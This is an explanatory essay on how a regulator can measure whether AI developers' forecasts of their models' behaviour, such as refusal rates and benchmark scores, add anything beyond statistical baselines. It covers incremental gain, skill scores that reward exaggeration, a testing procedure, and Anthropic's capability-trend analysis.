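Even with a good baseline, comparing two scores can hide what a forecaster knows. Suppose the outcome of each item depends on two independent facts, A and B, each true half the time. A might be that the request mentions a weapon, which the baseline can read from the prompt. B might be that the request contains a phrase that, according to a study of the model's internals, affects refusal. The probability that the model refuses is:

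| | B true | B false |
|---|---|---|
| A true | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A false | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A baseline that uses only A predicts 70% when A is true and 30% when it is false, and its Brier score is 0.21. A forecaster who knows only B makes the same two predictions on different items and also scores 0.21, so subtracting one score from the other gives the forecaster zero skill. But a forecast using both facts would score 0.17, so adding the forecaster's knowledge to the baseline could remove 19% of its remaining error. Under the log score, either fact alone gives 0.611 and both together give 0.509.

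A second developer who copied the baseline would also score 0.21 and have a skill of zero. The subtraction gives both developers the same skill, although only the first can add anything to the baseline.

With enough data to combine the forecaster's and the baseline's predictions well, the combination should be at least as accurate as the better of the two. The difference between their scores is therefore a lower bound on what the forecaster adds. A forecaster that is less accurate than the baseline can still improve it, as long as the two make different mistakes.

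### Measuring the incremental gain

A more direct approach is to add the forecaster's predictions to the baseline's and measure the improvement, which is the incremental gain. One simple way to combine them is:

logit P(yes) = a + b · logit(baseline) + c · logit(forecaster)

A program fits a, b and c to one set of items and calculates the error on another. It then does the same without the forecaster's term, and the difference between the two errors is the gain. If the program didn't refit the baseline, the forecaster would get credit for merely correcting the baseline's overconfidence.

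The method of combining the predictions also matters. In the example with facts A and B, the baseline and the forecaster both give 70% when both facts are true. Their average is therefore 70%, although the true probability is 90%. Averaging has a Brier score of 0.19, which achieves only half of the possible improvement. With a = 0 and both weights at about 1.3, the formula gives the true probability for every item and scores 0.17.

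Separate items are necessary because some value of c will almost always improve the fit to the items used to choose it, even if the forecasts are random. The regulator can fit the formula to half the items, score the other half, then swap the halves. Fitting the extra weight on 120 items adds about 0.004 to the expected log score, so a forecaster with very little to add may show a slightly negative gain.

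Researchers who study model internals developed the same idea for probes. To find out what a layer's activations represent, they had often trained one probe on the activations and another on a baseline, then subtracted the scores. In *Conditional probing* (2021), John Hewitt and colleagues instead trained a probe on the baseline and the activations together, and measured how much it improved on the baseline alone. Their baseline was word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers that doesn't depend on context. They found that properties such as a word's part of speech were accessible in deeper layers than earlier results had suggested.

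Their measure counts only the information that a given type of probe can use. A prediction evaluation has the same limitation, since a simple formula may miss useful information in a forecast. With the log score, the gain estimates how much information about the results the formula can extract from the forecasts beyond what the baseline contains.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal measured how much explanations of a model's behaviour help people predict its outputs, by asking people for predictions before and after they saw the explanations. They tested five kinds of explanation on text and tabular data, and found clear evidence of an improvement in very few cases. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much they helped, which is a reason to doubt a developer's own impression of how well it understands its model.

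Julien Colin and colleagues ran a larger experiment with image classifiers and 1,150 participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022). They compared people who saw explanations with people who did not. How much the explanations helped varied widely between the three situations they tested.

In both experiments, the baseline was a person who had everything except the explanation. A regulator could copy this design by having two teams forecast the same items, one with access to the model's internals and the other with only the record of its behaviour. The teams would need similar skill and experience, or the first team might do better because of its forecasters instead of its access to the internals.

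### Scores that reward exaggeration

A skill score can encourage forecasters to misreport what they believe, even when it is built from a rule that rewards honesty, such as the Brier score. Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery explain this in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2007). It happens because the skill score divides by the baseline's error, which depends on the outcome being forecast.

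Suppose the regulator calculates the skill on each item and then averages the results. The baseline gives a 95% chance that the model will refuse, and the forecaster agrees. If the forecaster reports 95%, their skill is 0. If they report 99.99% instead, their skill is almost 1 whenever the model refuses, because the baseline's error of 0.0025 is much larger than theirs. When the model complies, their skill is only −0.11. The average is about 0.94, although the forecaster has no information beyond the baseline.

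Summing the errors before dividing, instead of dividing item by item, reduces this problem. If every item is like the one above, a forecaster who wants the highest expected skill should still say about 99.8% with ten items, but only about 95.4% with 240. The incentive to exaggerate is therefore strongest in small tests, and in averages of the skills in small categories.

The safest reward is the baseline's error minus the forecaster's. The forecaster can't influence the baseline's error, so it still does best by reporting the probabilities it believes. If the regulator wants each category to count equally, it can divide each category's difference by a number fixed in advance, such as r(1 − r), where r is the category's past rate. A pass mark can bring back the incentive to misreport, because a developer that expects to fall just short has a reason to gamble on extreme forecasts.

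Incremental gain has a different weakness, which is that it measures whether forecasts contain information but not whether the stated probabilities should be taken at face value. A forecaster who always says 60% when they believe 95%, and 40% when they believe 5%, loses nothing, because the fitted weight c corrects for the understated confidence. A regulator should therefore publish the plain difference in errors alongside the gain.

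### A procedure

The following steps would put these ideas into practice:

1. Before anyone sees the test items, the regulator chooses the baselines and freezes their code. They could include category rates, the previous version's behaviour, a scaling law for items about scores, and a language model that reads the description of each item.
2. The regulator gives the baselines the same information and compute as the forecaster. If a developer uses private records of earlier models, the baselines should use them too. Otherwise the gain may only show that the developer has better records.
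3. A program combines the baselines into one, using the initial test results. Picking the most accurate baseline after the test would be unfair to the forecaster, since the lowest of several errors is partly luck.
4. The regulator scores the combined baseline as if it were a forecaster, to check that its gain is zero. After the test it can also shuffle the forecaster's predictions within each category, which should remove any gain that comes from knowledge of particular items.
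5. The forecaster submits a probability for every item, and someone then runs the tests.
6. The regulator calculates the gain on held-out items and publishes it with the plain difference in errors, the results for each category and a measure of uncertainty.

The uncertainty can easily be larger than the effect. A forecaster who gets 69% of 240 independent items right has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the standard error is larger if the items are related, as in the AIMO challenge.

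Comparing the forecaster with the baseline item by item makes an advantage much easier to detect. The forecaster with a Brier score of 0.12 has an advantage of 0.0175 over the category rates. Suppose this all comes from splitting the 65% items into two equal groups with chances of about 84% and 46%. If the regulator treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference over 240 items is about 0.018, as large as the advantage.

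Most of that uncertainty comes from luck that affects both scores. For example, an unlikely result on a 95% item adds the same penalty to each. If the regulator calculates the standard error from the difference in penalties on each item, it falls to about 0.0076, and the advantage is 2.3 times the standard error. But if the 240 items contain only as much information as 30 independent ones, the standard error rises to about 0.021, and the regulator can't tell whether the forecaster has added anything.

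CAWCR lists bootstrapping among the usual ways to estimate such uncertainty. It involves drawing many new samples from the items, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the result varies between samples. When items are related, such as variants of one maths problem, each draw should take the whole group.

### A trend line as the baseline

Anthropic has compared its own models with a statistical baseline since April 2026. It uses a version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number using item response theory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview plots this index against time, including only models that raised Anthropic's best score. It fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, and it measures how much progress has sped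 up.

The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models Anthropic used as the breakpoint between the lines. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page that summarises the card, reports that the rate of progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview is the only model after the Opus 4.6 breakpoint, so the ratio of 4.3 depends on a single new result.

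Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after the Mythos Preview card. The Opus 4.7 system card fits a line to eight models up to Opus 4.6 and measures each model's distance from it. The line rises about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above the line, or roughly five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7 is only about 1.0 point above it, which Anthropic considers within the error of the trend.

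Opus 4.7's return to the old line did not lower the slope ratio, because Anthropic left the model out of the calculation. It had scored below Mythos Preview and so had not set a new record. The ratio therefore doesn't reflect the clearest sign so far that the jump might not last.

The distances are also uncertain. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is about which benchmarks to include. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it used for earlier releases. On this smaller set, Opus 4.7 scored 154.1, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Mythos Preview scored 158.3. Anthropic also repeated its analysis for each past release, using only the data available at the time, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend.

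The part of a result that a baseline fails to explain is called a residual. A residual of 5.8 points shows that Mythos Preview did better than its release date would suggest, but several causes could have produced it:

- Anthropic attributes the improvement to advances by human researchers, who told it in interviews that they had no significant help from AI. It admits that this is the evidence it is least able to support publicly.
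- The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributes it to the model's extra size.
- *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis published on Substack, considers an unusual amount of training compute, and also the possibility that Anthropic optimises more for its internal benchmarks.

If compute was the cause, a baseline that included it might have predicted most of the jump. The line uses only the date, so the residual includes the effects of everything else that changed. Later results can narrow down the causes, but they can also conflict. The Opus 4.7 result suggested that the jump was specific to Mythos Preview, but thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* notes that the later Opus 5 scored 162.1 and was the first Opus model on the steeper Mythos line.

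A residual also doesn't measure a forecaster's skill. Measuring that would have required someone at Anthropic to predict the model's score before the tests. An employee who knew only that the model was unusually large might have predicted the score more accurately than the trend line did, without any mechanistic understanding.

### Understanding that agrees with the statistics

A developer might trace how its model recognises harmful requests and work out that the model will refuse 95% of requests for help with burglary. If a tally of past refusals also gives 95%, the developer gets no credit for the prediction. This seems unfair because the developer has learned something real, and a gain of zero over the tally doesn't show that the developer understands nothing.

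The regulator could instead average the forecasts' improvement over a coin flip and their improvement over the baseline. The developer in the burglary example would then get half the credit for its improvement over a coin flip. But a developer that had copied the tally would get the same credit, because both submitted the same numbers. Incremental gain is still the better measure for a regulator that wants to know whether a developer can predict more than statistics can.

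It is fairer to include items on which the mechanism and the tally should give different forecasts. Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation, for example, had its largest advantage on changed prompts where the model's accuracy fell most. If the developer's account of refusal is correct, it should have a similar advantage on some new kind of request. If the two forecasts never differ on anything the regulator can test, the regulator has little need to pay for the more expensive one.

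A regulator can check how much room a test leaves for such an advantage before using it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) did this for safety benchmarks, which are supposed to measure something other than general ability. It reduced the results of 26 chat models on a set of ordinary capability tests to one score per model, then compared the models' ranks on this score with their ranks on each safety benchmark. MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 0.787 with the capability score and 0.798 with training compute, which was estimated for 21 of the models. The average correlation between capability tests was only 0.675.

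A forecaster could therefore predict much of how models rank on MT-Bench from their training compute alone. Ren and colleagues found it hard to guess which safety benchmarks would be independent of general ability, so they recommend measuring the correlation. They add that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Even when the correlation is low, another baseline, such as the previous model version's results, may still predict the next version's results well.

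Keeping only the items that the baseline gets wrong makes the score meaningless. Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 burglary requests, and the regulator builds a test from the 50 that it granted. A forecaster who always predicts the opposite of the baseline will be right every time. Adding 50 of the refused requests to balance the test doesn't solve the problem. The baseline's 95% forecast now has a Brier score of 0.4525. A forecaster who says 50% for everything scores 0.25, which is a skill of 0.45, without knowing anything about the model.

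The regulator can avoid this by choosing items without using the results. For example, it could pick requests where the baseline's forecast is close to 50%, or where two baselines disagree. If failures are so rare that the regulator has to include all of them, it can weight the items to restore the original balance. In the burglary example, each of the 50 refused requests would count 19 times, because it represents 19 of the original 950. The baseline's Brier score would return to 0.0475, and the forecaster who says 50% for everything would have a skill of about −4.3.
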